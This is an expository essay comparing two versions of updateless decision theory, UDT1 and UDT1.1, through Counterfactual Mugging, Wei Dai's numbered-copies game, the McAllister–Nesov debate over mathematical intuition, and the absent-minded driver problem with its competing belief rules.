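# Choosing single responses versus entire input-output maps in updateless decision theory

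## Two versions of updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice for agents whose behaviour others can predict or copy. An agent following UDT does what its prior beliefs recommend for its situation, and still gives weight to possibilities that its observations have ruled out. Wei Dai set out the first version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) on the online forum LessWrong, and a revision followed in February 2010.

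In both versions, the agent's input is everything it has seen and remembers when it must respond. In the 2009 version, UDT1 (also written UDT1.0), the agent searches for the best response to that one input. In the 2010 version, UDT1.1, the agent first searches for the best input-output map, a function that assigns a response to every input it might receive, and then gives the response that this map assigns to its actual input. Dai had assumed that the two procedures were equivalent, until a small game with two copies of one agent gave him reason to doubt this. They are equivalent in many problems, and it matters which ones, because the number of maps grows very rapidly with the number of inputs.

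### Acting on the prior

Decision theorists usually rank options by expected utility. A utility is a number for how good the agent considers an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines the expected utility of an act as a probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. For an agent whose utility equals the number of dollars it receives, a ticket with a one in three chance of paying $30, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 10.

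A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent holds before it observes anything. The standard advice is to update the prior on each observation, by dropping the possibilities that the observation excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to sum to one, and then to choose the act with the highest expected utility under the new probabilities. This seems right for most choices. Someone who sees rain and is deciding whether to take an umbrella has no reason to consider what would have happened in sunshine, but only because nothing they do in the rain affects what happens in the sunshine. That may no longer hold when someone else can predict the agent.

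Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) gave the standard example. Omega, a perfectly honest being that predicts well, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if the agent would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for the money. An agent that updates on this result sees that paying would only lose it $100, so it refuses. Before the toss, the same agent would have calculated an expected gain of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950 from paying and zero from refusing.

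Nesov set up the problem to rule out the obvious reasons to pay. The agent hears about the game only after the toss, so it cannot bind itself beforehand with a contract. The deal will never recur, so paying cannot build a reputation for later deals. Nesov also specified a deterministic coin, which lands the same way in almost all the parallel worlds of quantum theory, so the agent cannot count on copies elsewhere collecting the prize.

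Some commenters on the post saw no reason to pay once the coin had landed, because the $100 buys nothing. One reply was to imagine that the coin had instead landed heads, and that Omega said it would have paid $10,000 but had simulated the agent and found that it would refuse to pay on tails. The agent would then wish it were the sort of agent that pays, which means paying when tails comes up. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, put the updateless answer more bluntly in *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010). By assumption, the decision affects both the heads world and the tails world, and the two have equal weight, so learning which one the agent is in doesn't change what it should do. A sceptic can still deny that an agent should care about a world it knows to be unreal. UDT1 and UDT1.1 do not differ on that point, since both evaluate the decision from the agent's position before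 the toss.

The advice to pay depends on what the prior contains. A commenter, Caspian, imagined a rival called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to any agent that would have refused Omega. Let p be the prior probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − p that of meeting Omega. A disposition to pay Omega then gains $4,950 × (1 − p) on average, and a disposition to refuse gains $10,000 × p, so paying is better as long as p is below about 33 percent. Even after Omega shows up, an updateless agent must still take No-mega into account, because it does not condition on that observation.

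### World programs and mathematical intuition

Dai first asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with access to its own source code, S, and a string of bits, X, that contains all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm has to return an output string, Y. The question is what follows if S returns Y on input X rather than some alternative, Z.

To answer it, Dai treats the world as a program, called a world program, that runs S somewhere inside it, perhaps in several places. The most direct consequence of returning Y is that every part of the world program that calls S with input X receives Y, and the effects can be traced from there. Dai calls these the computational consequences of the choice. The logical consequences form a wider class. The world program may contain other code that always gives the same output as S, gives only the first bit of S's output, or matches S on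 only some inputs. The choice of Y bears on what all of this code does. The theory can therefore cover both copies and predictions with one idea. Omega may run a duplicate of the agent or reason about its code from the outside, and in either case Omega's conclusion depends logically on what S returns.

An agent is rarely sure which program its world is, so Dai gives it a list of world programs, ⟨P₁, P₂, P₃, …⟩, and a utility function over the ways that all of them might run. If the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in the others, this reduces to a prior that gives each program a probability and a utility for each way that a single program might run. Dai suggested that the list should include every mathematical structure by default.

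Nobody can trace all the logical consequences of an output through all of these programs. Dai therefore assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine", a component that produces probabilities for what would happen in the world programs given each possible output. Dai left open how it does this, because how to reason under uncertainty about mathematics was an open problem. Much depends on this placeholder, including most of the later disagreement over what UDT1 can and cannot do.

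The algorithm contains no updating step. If a world program never calls S with input X, and nothing in it depends logically on what S returns for X, then it contributes the same amount to the expected utility of every response. The agent can leave that program out of the comparison without setting its probability to zero. For example, when an updateless agent sees rain and decides whether to take an umbrella, the possible world with a sunny afternoon adds the same amount to the expected utility of both choices, so the agent takes the umbrella, as an agent that updates would. In Counterfactual Mugging, the agent can see that one of the worlds is not the actual one, but what happens in that world depends on the agent's response, so it stays in the comparison.

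### The two formulas

Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote both versions out in a common notation. To specify a UDT1 agent, a designer needs the following:

- P = ⟨P₁, P₂, …⟩, the sequence of world programs.
- A set of possible inputs X and a set of possible outputs Y. An output is what this literature also calls a response or an action.
- E = ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩, a sequence with one execution history for each world program. An execution history is a record of how a program runs, so a single E describes how every world on the list turns out. The designer supplies the set of all such sequences that might occur.
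- U(E), the utility the agent attaches to that whole sequence.
- M(X, Y, E), the mathematical intuition. This is the probability that each program Pᵢ has the history Eᵢ if the algorithm returns Y upon receiving X. For any given X and Y, these probabilities sum to one over all E.

On receiving X, a UDT1 agent computes for every possible output Y

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

and returns the output for which this sum is largest. Here Σ_E means a sum over all the sequences of histories. The formula is an ordinary expected utility, a probability times a utility for each way things might go. What is unusual is the role of X. In a theory with updating, X would be evidence, and the agent would use it to discard some of the histories. In M it is half of a supposition, "the algorithm returns Y on X", and histories in which the agent never receives X keep whatever probability they have under that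 supposition.

A UDT1.1 agent needs one more ingredient, a set of input-output maps f that the agent might, for all it knows, be implementing. For each of them it computes

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

and it picks the map f∗ with the highest value. When the input X arrives, the agent returns f∗(X), the entry for X in that map. The world programs, the histories and the utility function all stay as they were. Only M changes. Where it took an input and an output as separate arguments, it now takes a complete map, and M(f, E) is the probability of the histories E if the agent implements f from end to end. McAllister points out that this calculation does not depend on any input, so an agent that remembers f∗ never has to compute another expected utility.

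Dai had come close to this idea in the comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He suggested that, on input X, an agent should return whatever its creator, given unlimited time and computing power, would have written for X in a giant lookup table of optimal outputs. Such a table is an input-output map, but Dai presented the suggestion as a separate idea and asked how it related to the updateless algorithm. The creator would fill in the table using their own decision theory, which need not be updateless.

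Counterfactual Mugging shows the formulas at work. Dai's world program swaps the sides of the coin, so that Omega asks for money on heads. The agent begins with a balance of $100. In the heads run, the program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". In the tails run, it calls a prediction routine that works out what S would return for "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". Utility is the final balance, and the two runs count equally. In McAllister's notation the even odds of the coin sit inside U, which is half the balance after the heads run plus half the balance after the tails run. With a perfect predictor the figures are these:

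| Response to "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The difference is Nesov's $4,950. An agent that updated on "heads" would look only at the second column, see $0 against $100, and refuse.

The predictor does not have to be perfect. Dai requires only that paying make a prediction of payment more likely "by a sufficiently large margin". Let a be the probability that the routine predicts payment if S pays, and b the probability that it predicts payment if S refuses. Paying is then worth 50 + 5,000a and refusing 100 + 5,000b, so the agent should pay whenever a exceeds b by more than one percentage point. The mathematical intuition estimates a and b.

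UDT1.1 adds nothing in this case. The world program calls S with a single input, "heads", so a complete map is just a response to "heads", and there are two such maps. M(f, E) for the map that pays equals M("heads", pay, E), and likewise for the map that refuses. Both agents compare $5,050 with $100, and both pay. If "tails" were also listed as an input, there would be four maps, but nothing depends on the response to "tails", so the two maps that pay on "heads" would each be worth $5,050 and the other two $100. The algorithms can choose differently only if at least two inputs call for responses and the value of one response depends on another.

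### What it means to choose one response

When more than one input matters, the UDT1 formula leaves something out. It asks what would happen if the agent returned Y on X, and the answer may depend on what the same agent returns on its other inputs. The link between the two formulas makes the gap visible. Write w(f) for the probability that f is the complete map the agent implements, given that it returns Y on X. Only maps that assign Y to X can have any weight. If the agent's behaviour affects the world only through its map, then

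EU_X(Y) = Σ_f w(f) · EU(f)

where the sum runs over maps. A UDT1 agent thus scores a response by averaging over the complete maps that contain it, and everything turns on the weights. People who discuss UDT1 have filled them in differently, often without remarking on it.

On the correlated reading, the mathematical intuition, M, sets the weights. The agent considers how its other responses would probably vary with the one it is choosing. This reading fits Dai's text best, because M has to account for all the logical consequences of returning Y, and these plausibly include what the same code returns on a neighbouring input. The drawback is that UDT1 then gives no definite verdict until someone specifies M's probabilities, which Dai's post does not do.

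On the fixed-response reading, the agent takes its responses to all other inputs as given and improves only the present one. All the weight goes to a single map, the one the agent would otherwise implement, but with the entry for X changed to Y. Several later expositions of the theory describe UDT1 this way. A commenter under Slepnev's *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* (2018) compared the agent's situation to a team game, in which each player is the same agent with a different input and all the players want the same thing. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing their own move alone, but the team may still get a poor result. The commenter thought that UDT1 shared this weakness and UDT1.1 did not.

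Slepnev prefers a proof-based reading, which drops the weights. A UDT1 agent that receives X looks for provable statements of the form "if all my instances that receive X respond this way, utility is such and such", and acts on the best one it finds. A UDT1.1 agent looks for provable statements about entire input-output maps. Slepnev uses proofs because they separate what we know about the two theories from what we hope they would do with a good enough intuition.

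All three readings give the same result in Counterfactual Mugging. There are no other responses to correlate with or hold fixed, and if Omega's routine is provably accurate, the agent can prove what each response is worth. Even on the fixed-response reading, Omega's prediction varies with the agent's choice, because Omega predicts the response to "heads", which is the response the agent is choosing. An agent that held the prediction fixed would refuse to pay, and it would not be following UDT1 on any of the readings.

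The readings differ in a slightly richer game. An agent sees a coin land heads or tails and may ask for $20 or $10. It receives that amount if it would have asked for the same amount had the coin landed the other way, and nothing otherwise. UDT1.1 solves the game by comparing the four possible maps, which are worth $20, $10, $0 and $0, so the agent asks for $20 whichever way the coin lands.

UDT1's answer depends on the reading. On the correlated reading, if the agent's intuition makes it certain that it responds to heads and tails alike, it compares $20 with $10 and asks for $20. If its intuition treats the other response as independent, with a probability below one third of being $20, it asks for $10. On the fixed-response reading, the agent matches whatever it would have done on the other side. If that was $10, it asks for $10, and changing one response alone would not help. On the proof-based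 reading, the agent may prove nothing it can act on, because what it gets for asking for $20 on heads depends on what it asks for on tails, and a statement about its response to heads does not specify its response to tails.

So a claim that UDT1 solves or fails at some problem may be true on one reading of UDT1 and false on another. Slepnev writes that if UDT1 used mathematical intuition instead of proofs, it might solve some problems it fails at in the proof-based setting, and that the only way to find out is to formalize the intuition.

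## Two numbered copies who must choose differently

Dai revised his theory because of the following game. Omega tells an agent that it has just copied the agent and given each copy a different number, 1 or 2. Each copy then chooses option A or option B without talking to the other. Each copy gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

Both copies really exist, both want the same outcome, and each knows the rules and its own number. Someone who thinks it foolish to pay in Counterfactual Mugging has no reason to object to this setup. The only difficulty is that one copy's best response depends on what the same agent does on a different input.

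Dai had expected UDT1 to handle this on its own because it accounts for logical correlation, meaning that one copy's output has implications for the output of another copy running the same code. He concluded from the numbered copies example that accounting for logical correlation was not enough.

### Two guesses about the other copy

Let the agent's algorithm be S, so S(1) is copy 1's choice and S(2) is copy 2's. Copy 1 wants to know what it would get by choosing A. That depends on S(2), so the mathematical intuition has to determine what S(1) = A implies about S(2). Dai argued that neither possible answer is useful.

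Suppose S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. The options differ only in name, so by symmetry S(1) = B implies S(2) = B. Either way, both copies choose the same option. The agent therefore expects $0 from each option, and each copy gets $0 whichever option the agent returns.

Now suppose that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A, so copy 1 expects $10 either way. It has no reason to prefer either option, so it might as well choose A. But copy 2 runs the same code, so it is also indifferent and also chooses A. Each copy again gets $0, though this time it expected $10.

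The agent loses whether it expects the copies to match or to differ. If it expects them to match, it is right about the other copy but still loses. If it expects them to differ, it is wrong, because both copies settle the tie the same way. Dai relied on two separate symmetries to reach this conclusion. He treated the options as interchangeable when he went from what follows from A to what follows from B, and he treated the copies as interchangeable when he concluded that copy 2 would settle its tie as copy 1 did. Most objections to his argument are that one of these symmetries does not hold.

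Dai suspected that timeless decision theory, a related proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, had the same fault, but he did not understand it well enough to be sure.

### Four maps and a tie

A UDT1.1 agent first compares the possible input-output maps, without using its own number. With two inputs and two options for each, there are four maps.

| Response to 1 | Response to 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
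| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

A map specifies both copies' choices, so the agent no longer has to ask what one copy's choice implies about the other's. Two maps tie for best. In Dai's account, the agent takes the one that comes first in its list, which returns A for input 1 and B for input 2. Both copies run the same search and choose the same map, so copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

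The search alone would not have achieved this. If each copy picked one of the two best maps at random, they would pick the same map half the time and win. The rest of the time, copy 1 would follow one map and copy 2 the other, so both would choose A or both would choose B. Each copy would expect $5, the same as if both had flipped coins. UDT1.1 therefore needs a tie-breaking rule, a fixed order that makes every copy pick the same map among equally good ones. Any fixed order will do, and in this game it raises each copy's expected payoff from $5 to $10.

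UDT1 could also win with a different rule for ties, but a rule for ties between single responses has to suit the game. The agent that expects its copies to differ would win if it settled ties in favour of A on input 1 and B on input 2. Suppose instead that the game pays each copy $10 for matching, and the agent expects them to match. Both options again tie at $10, but the same rule now makes the copies choose differently and lose the money. UDT1.1's rule doesn't have to suit the game, because the tied maps in the matching game are "always A" and "always B", and the copies win with whichever comes first.

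### What one copy can do alone

Randomizing gives the copies more room. Let p be the probability that copy 1 chooses A and q the probability that copy 2 does, with independent draws. The choices differ if copy 1 lands on A and copy 2 on B, or the reverse, so each copy expects

10[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

dollars. On the fixed-response reading of UDT1, copy 1 takes q as given and adjusts only p. Choosing A for certain is worth 10(1 − q) and choosing B for certain is worth 10q. Copy 1 should therefore choose A if q is below one half and B if q is above one half. If q is exactly one half, nothing copy 1 does makes any difference. The same holds for copy 2 with p and q exchanged.

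This leaves three stable pairs of probabilities, meaning that neither copy can gain by changing only its own probability. Two are the winning maps, p = 1 with q = 0 and p = 0 with q = 1, which give each copy $10. In the third, both copies play 50/50 and each gets $5 on average. A copy that switched to always choosing A or always choosing B would still average $5, so it has no reason to change.

The copies could do better by changing p and q together. If copy 1 raises p by e while copy 2 lowers q by e, each expects 5 + 20e² dollars, which rises to the full $10 when e reaches one half. Neither change would have gained anything by itself.

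Under the fixed-response reading, improving one response helps only if the agent is right about the rest of its map, and the reading gives the agent no way to ensure this. If each copy assumes that the other would choose A, both switch to B, and their choices still match.

Playing 50/50 is the best the copies can do if their choices don't depend on their numbers. With p = q, each expects 20p(1 − p) dollars, which is never more than $5. An agent that believed its copies would always use the same probability could flip a coin and expect half the prize, whereas Dai's agent, which returns a definite A or B, gets nothing. One commenter asked whether UDT allows randomization, and another answered that the agent should not want it here. Omega has given each copy a unique number, so a well-chosen deterministic rule that uses the number wins every time.

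### A is 1 and B is 2

Several readers thought the game was easy. One of them, Mitchell_Porter, said that he and his copy had to choose differently, and that pairing A with 1 and B with 2 came to mind. Since it came so naturally to him, there was a good chance his copy would think of it too, so as copy 1 he chose A. Another commenter wanted to reject Dai's appeal to symmetry altogether, arguing that receiving a 1 and receiving a 2 are not really symmetrical, and that pairing A with 1 makes more sense than pairing it with 2.

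Dai replied that this missed the point. He was asking whether the right decision "can be made through consideration of logical correlation alone". Nobody doubted that the copies could find the right choices by some method, and he had given one himself. He complained more generally that people respond to a decision problem by describing how they would handle it, when the task is to design an algorithm that can handle that problem and every other one it might face.

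This seems a fair answer to Porter. His method depends on his having learned the alphabet. A third commenter asked what he would do if Omega offered "a blegg and a rube", made-up things with no customary order, and perhaps listed them in a different order for the copy. Porter's method is also closer to UDT1.1 than to UDT1, because he thought of a complete pairing of numbers with letters and only then looked up the letter for his own number.

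The point that 1 and 2 are different is stronger. The two runs of the algorithm receive different inputs, and code can treat different inputs differently, but Dai's description of UDT1 doesn't specify that it should do so in the way this game rewards. One commenter argued that ordinary expected utility maximization solves the game as long as the agent tends to break ties as Porter does, and that an agent without this tendency would want to develop it if it expected such games. The reply was that this sounded like a decision theory of "Decide to use the best decision theory."

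### Spades and clubs

Both copies win with UDT1.1 because they run the same search over the same list of input-output maps. Dai called his fix straightforward only for agents that already share source code and preferences.

McAllister asked what would happen if the agents had the same preferences but different code. The labels 1 and 2 have an obvious order. If Omega instead labels one agent ♠ and the other ♣, neither agent knows how the other represents these symbols internally, so neither can rely on the other to put the maps in the same order. Each can work out that two maps are best, but they may still choose different ones.

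Some commenters looked for an order of the suits that everyone would find. One proposed alphabetical order, which puts clubs before spades, but someone objected that card players put spades before clubs. A search for "spades, hearts, diamonds, clubs" returned 4,090 pages and a search for the reverse order returned 2,950, from which one participant concluded that there was no reliable consensus. The commenter who had proposed alphabetical order admitted that it would help little if the players did not share a language.

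A convention is worth following even if the other agent might not share it. Let c be the probability that the other agent uses the same convention, and suppose that otherwise it is equally likely to choose either option. An agent that follows the convention then expects 10c + 5(1 − c) = 5(1 + c) dollars, which is more than it would expect from flipping a coin whenever c is above zero. One commenter defended pairing 1 with A on roughly these grounds, since the other player may well come from a similar culture. But a common culture doesn't guarantee the full $10, because that requires c to be 1, as it is when the agents run identical code.

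McAllister thought that his problem would go away if each agent could read the other's source code, and another commenter agreed that this would make the game easy. It probably would, though the agents would need to use what they read in compatible ways. If each adopted the other's order, they would still disagree. Someone also suggested that agents with different code could coordinate by predicting each other. Dai said he did not yet see how this could work, and asked for a demonstration on his own game.

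The problem is harder when the agents have different preferences. Dai described a game between two agents that differ only in their preferences and know each other's code. Each chooses C or D, and neither can randomize.

| | Agent 2 chooses C | Agent 2 chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses C | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |
| Agent 1 chooses D | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |

The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff. Agent 1 likes the bottom-left cell best and agent 2 likes the top-right best, so neither sees a tie and a tie-breaking rule doesn't help. If each picked its favourite combination and played its own part in it, both would choose D and get nothing.

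Dai concluded that if considering logical correlations can fail even when two copies want the same thing, it is unlikely to lead agents with different goals to a good and fair outcome in general. He thought it might be necessary to work from the top down, as Slepnev had been trying to do, by first specifying a fair way to merge the agents' preferences and then finding out how to get them to join such an arrangement.

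### McAllister's winning UDT1 agent

Nesov, who had invented Counterfactual Mugging, did not accept that UDT1 fails even for identical copies. He thought each copy could decide for itself while treating the other as part of its environment. Dai replied that he had taken this approach himself in UDT1, until he found the problem with the numbered copies.

Nesov objected to the symmetry between the options. S is a definite program, so S(1) is in fact either A or B. If it is A, then "S(1) = B" is false, and a false statement implies anything. The agent usually can't prove whether "S(1) = A" or "S(1) = B" is the false statement, so it has to work with probabilities. The probability that copy 2 chooses B if copy 1 chooses A may differ from the probability that copy 2 chooses A if copy 1 chooses B. Dai replied that something in the algorithm would have to treat the two cases differently, and that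 he could find nothing in UDT1 that did.

McAllister agreed with Nesov that UDT1 could handle the game, and tried to show it by exhibiting an agent that does. There is one world program, which runs the algorithm once on each input, and it has four possible execution histories, one for each combination of choices. The agent's utility is the total that the copies receive, $20 or nothing. McAllister then chose a mathematical intuition that gives probability one to a single history for each response:

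| Copy | History expected if it returns A | History expected if it returns B | It returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy 1 A, copy 2 B ($20) | Copy 1 B, copy 2 B ($0) | A |
| 2 | Copy 1 A, copy 2 A ($0) | Copy 1 A, copy 2 B ($20) | B |

An agent with this intuition follows the UDT1 formula exactly and wins. The formalism allows such an intuition, since McAllister's write-up requires only that it contain enough information about the world programs to assign probabilities to their histories.

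The table also shows a case that Dai's argument left out, in which copy 2's choice does not vary with copy 1's. Dai had considered a copy 2 that always matches copy 1 and one that always differs from it. In the table, copy 1 expects copy 2 to choose B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 expects copy 1 to choose A whatever copy 2 does.

Nesov called this cheating. He wrote that McAllister had picked the winning choices himself and then "baptized them with mathematical intuition". With the same freedom, one could produce a UDT1 agent that makes the worst possible choice in any game.

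McAllister answered with criteria for a reasonable intuition, none of which assumes that we know the right choices:

- Certainty. For each response, the intuition gives probability one to some history.
- Accuracy. The agent actually gets the utility that it expects when it responds.
- Counterfactual accuracy. If someone reached into the program and changed its response to one input, leaving its other response alone, the result would be the history that the intuition had predicted for the changed response.

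He then went through every case. The intuition has sixteen entries, one for each combination of input, response and history. Half of them are zero, because copy 1's choosing B cannot lead to a history in which it chooses A. Given certainty, copy 1 can have one of four expectations about copy 2. Once copy 1's choice is known, counterfactual accuracy determines copy 2's half of the table.

| What copy 1 expects of copy 2 | What the copies return | McAllister's verdict |
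|---|---|---|
| B in any case | A and B | Acceptable |
| A in any case | B and A | Acceptable |
| The opposite of copy 1's choice | Different options, after copy 1 breaks a tie | Fails counterfactual accuracy |
| The same as copy 1's choice | Different options, after copy 1 breaks a tie | Fails accuracy, since copy 1 expects $0 and the agent gets $20 |

Agents with either of the two acceptable intuitions win. Dai's losing agents, whose copies have the same kind of expectation about each other, break the rules. If both copies expect a match and both choose A, counterfactual accuracy fails, because changing copy 1's choice alone would not have changed copy 2's. If both expect to differ and both choose A, they get nothing, though they expected $20.

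McAllister's calculation is correct, but its success depends on this particular game. Counterfactual accuracy amounts to the fixed-response reading of UDT1, since it tests one copy's response while holding the other's fixed. Together, the criteria select the cases in which each copy correctly predicts the other's response and cannot do better by changing only its own. In Dai's game, the winning maps are the only definite choices that meet this description, and the certainty criterion excludes 50/50 play.

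In the earlier coin game, where the agent's requests for $20 or $10 have to match, the criteria allow a poor result. The agent may be certain that it asks for $10 on both heads and tails. It then correctly expects $10 from asking for $10 and nothing from asking for $20. The intuition meets all the criteria, but the agent gets $10 instead of $20.

McAllister was not optimistic that his criteria would be enough in general. He also would not have been surprised by a game in which counterfactual accuracy excluded every winning agent. The second problem seems less worrying, at least for agents that give definite responses in a world without chance. Changing one entry can't improve the best map, so an intuition built around that map passes the tests if the agent breaks any ties correctly.

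### Nesov's demand for a general procedure

With two acceptable intuitions left, Nesov asked which one the agent would have. McAllister said that the agent's builder could choose with a tie-breaker, such as alphabetical order, much as UDT1.1 does. Nesov objected that a builder chooses a general algorithm, not its results for one game. The algorithm takes in world programs and proposed decisions and produces probabilities, which change as it gets more computing power. To be certain what the other copy does, the algorithm would have to infer it logically, and Nesov did not see how it could do that from the statement of the problem. He thought that it ought to be uncertain, but that it might "tilt the balance one way a little bit", which might be enough to decide the game.

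A small calculation supports him. Suppose the agent's intuition starts with a probability for each of the four maps, and each copy evaluates a response by conditioning on it. "Always A" and "always B" have 40 percent each, A on 1 and B on 2 has 11 percent, and B on 1 and A on 2 has 9 percent. If copy 1 chooses A, the probability that copy 2 differs is 11/51, so copy 1 expects $2.16. If it chooses B, the probability is 9/49 and it expects $1.84, so it chooses A. For copy 2 the two figures are swapped, so it chooses B. Each copy collects $10, although the agent thought a match much more likely. The agent therefore wins even though its intuition is neither certain nor accurate by McAllister's standards.

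Some asymmetries don't help, though. If the probability of "always A" rises to 50 percent and that of "always B" falls to 30, with the other two maps unchanged, copy 1 expects $1.80 from A and $2.31 from B, copy 2 expects $1.53 from A and $2.68 from B, and both choose B. In general, the copies win only if the ratio of the larger probability to the smaller is greater for the two winning maps than for the two losing ones. There is no reason to expect this from an intuition designed for reasoning in general. Nesov was therefore right that a slight asymmetry can be enough, but Dai's complaint still holds in a weaker form, because UDT1 doesn't guarantee an asymmetry that helps.

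McAllister eventually asked whether Nesov wanted a formal theory that would show why a builder had to choose one of the winning UDT1 agents. Nesov more or less agreed, but he saw UDT as a scientific problem rather than an engineering one. In his view, we can write down UDT1 agents that choose badly because we don't yet understand mathematical intuition, and understanding it better would show that some of those designs are wrong.

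McAllister had shown that the definition of UDT1 does not imply failure in Dai's game. This is a modest correction to Dai's argument because, as Nesov pointed out, an unspecified intuition can be made to produce any choice. Nesov had explained what a solution would look like, but he did not have one. He accepted that UDT1.1 handles the numbered copies, since the agent controls both of them before it sees a number. He did not find this very interesting, because in an ordinary two-player game the other player was never one's copy. He expected that a solution must also exist for a single copy that already knows its number, but he could not yet describe it.

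### Agents that predict their own actions

Fifteen years later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) set out a mathematical theory that contains something like the procedure Nesov wanted. Its agents try to predict their own actions as well as their observations. An agent starts with a prior over "universes", each of which describes the agent and its surroundings together, including any other agents. In the most general version of the theory, universes with shorter descriptions receive higher prior probability.

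The agent evaluates an action by conditioning on taking it. This makes universes in which it acts that way more probable, which changes its predictions of how similar agents behave. The agent behaves as if its action decided which universe it lives in. The same rule produces the probabilities in every game, so nobody has to supply a table for each one.

The theory also avoids the problem Nesov raised, that a false statement about one's own choice implies anything. Meulemans and colleagues require "a grain of uncertainty", which means the agent gives every possible action a nonzero probability after every possible history. It can then always condition on an action, even one it is almost sure not to take.

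The main illustration is the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that knows its opponent is a perfect copy expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

The same kind of reasoning is less useful in Dai's game, which rewards the copies for choosing differently. The agents assume that "similar agents behave similarly in similar situations". For the numbered copies, this makes a match more likely, and if they are certain to match, both options are worthless. If the agent gives some probability to the copies differing, the result depends on small inequalities in its prior, as in the calculation with 40, 40, 11 and 9 percent. The theory guarantees that an agent's predictions approach the truth over a long history if its prior gives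 some probability to the actual universe. But Dai's copies choose only once, so they have no history from which to learn how the other breaks ties.

These agents are not updateless either, because they revise their beliefs after every observation and every action of their own. Updating does no harm with the numbered copies, since an agent that learns it is copy 1 still has copy 2 in its universe, but in Counterfactual Mugging it would lead the agent to refuse to pay. Meulemans and colleagues mention policy-evidential decision theory, which is closer to UDT1.1 because it evaluates complete policies, but they leave it aside as hard to formalize in their setting. Their own general procedure chooses the next action, and two copies that use it in Dai's game may still both choose A.

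## A driver who forgets, and policies that no single change improves

Dai's numbered copies are hard to coordinate because they receive different inputs. In an older problem, from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), one person makes two choices on the same input. A man in a bar late at night is planning his drive home. To get there he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which has a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and has a payoff of 0. If he drives past both, he can't turn back and must spend the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

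If he has to plan a definite action, exiting gets him 0 and continuing gets him 1, so he plans to continue. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, more than the 1 he gets at the motel. He wants to change his plan, although he always knew he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed. But if he would exit now, he would also have exited earlier, so this must be the first exit and he should continue after all.

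He can do better by randomizing. Suppose he continues with probability p at each exit, with a fresh draw each time. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so before the trip the policy is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The maximum is 4/3, at p = 2/3. Randomizing helps only because the driver can receive the same input twice in one trip. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an agent that never receives the same input twice in one run has a deterministic plan at least as good as any randomized one.

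An updateless agent has no difficulty here because the only input is "at an exit", so a complete input-output map is just a value of p. If the agent may return a probability, UDT1 and UDT1.1 search the same options and both return 2/3. The fixed-response reading gives the same result, because the one response applies at both exits. The LessWrong entry *absent minded driver dilemma* points out that the two decisions are correlated purely because of the driver's poor memory, without any predictions by Omega.

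### What the driver believes at an exit

An agent that updates has to ask where it probably is. Piccione and Rubinstein considered two rules for this.

One rule sets the driver's probability of being at the first exit by counting visits. Over many trips, he reaches the first exit every time and the second on a fraction p of them, so the first exit accounts for 1/(1 + p) of his visits, or 3/5 when p = 2/3. This rule applies the self-indication assumption (SIA), which makes the probability of being in a given position proportional to how often one should expect to be in it.

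Under the other rule, the driver gives each possible trip its ordinary probability and splits that equally among the exits he reaches on it. With p = 2/3, he stops at the first exit on 1/3 of trips and reaches both exits on the other 2/3. His probability of being at the first exit is then 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3. This is a version of the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which one reasons as if picked at random from the relevant moments within a world.

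Philosophers know this disagreement from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, SIA gives heads a probability of 1/3 and SSA gives it 1/2. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) calls the general versions of the two rules generalized thirding and generalized double halving.

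Piccione and Rubinstein had no firm view on which rule was right, but they described a bet that causes trouble for SSA. In Beauty's terms, at every waking someone offers her a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. If she thinks heads has probability 1/2 and judges each bet by itself, she always accepts. She wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half, for an average loss of 45 cents.

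To work out what he should do, the driver needs beliefs about his location and a view of what his present choice implies about the other exit. Suppose he has planned p = 2/3, believes he is at the first exit with probability 3/5, and considers a new p for the rest of the trip. The new policy is worth 4p − 3p² from the first exit and 4 − 3p from the second. The average, weighted by his beliefs, is highest at p = 1/3, so he would abandon his plan. The only plan he would keep under this reasoning is p = 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 before the trip, less than he would get by tossing a coin at each exit.

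This reasoning is wrong because it counts the second exit twice. The value from the first exit, 4p − 3p², already covers the whole trip, including what he does at the second exit. Adding the value from the second exit gives that choice extra weight, which always favours exiting.

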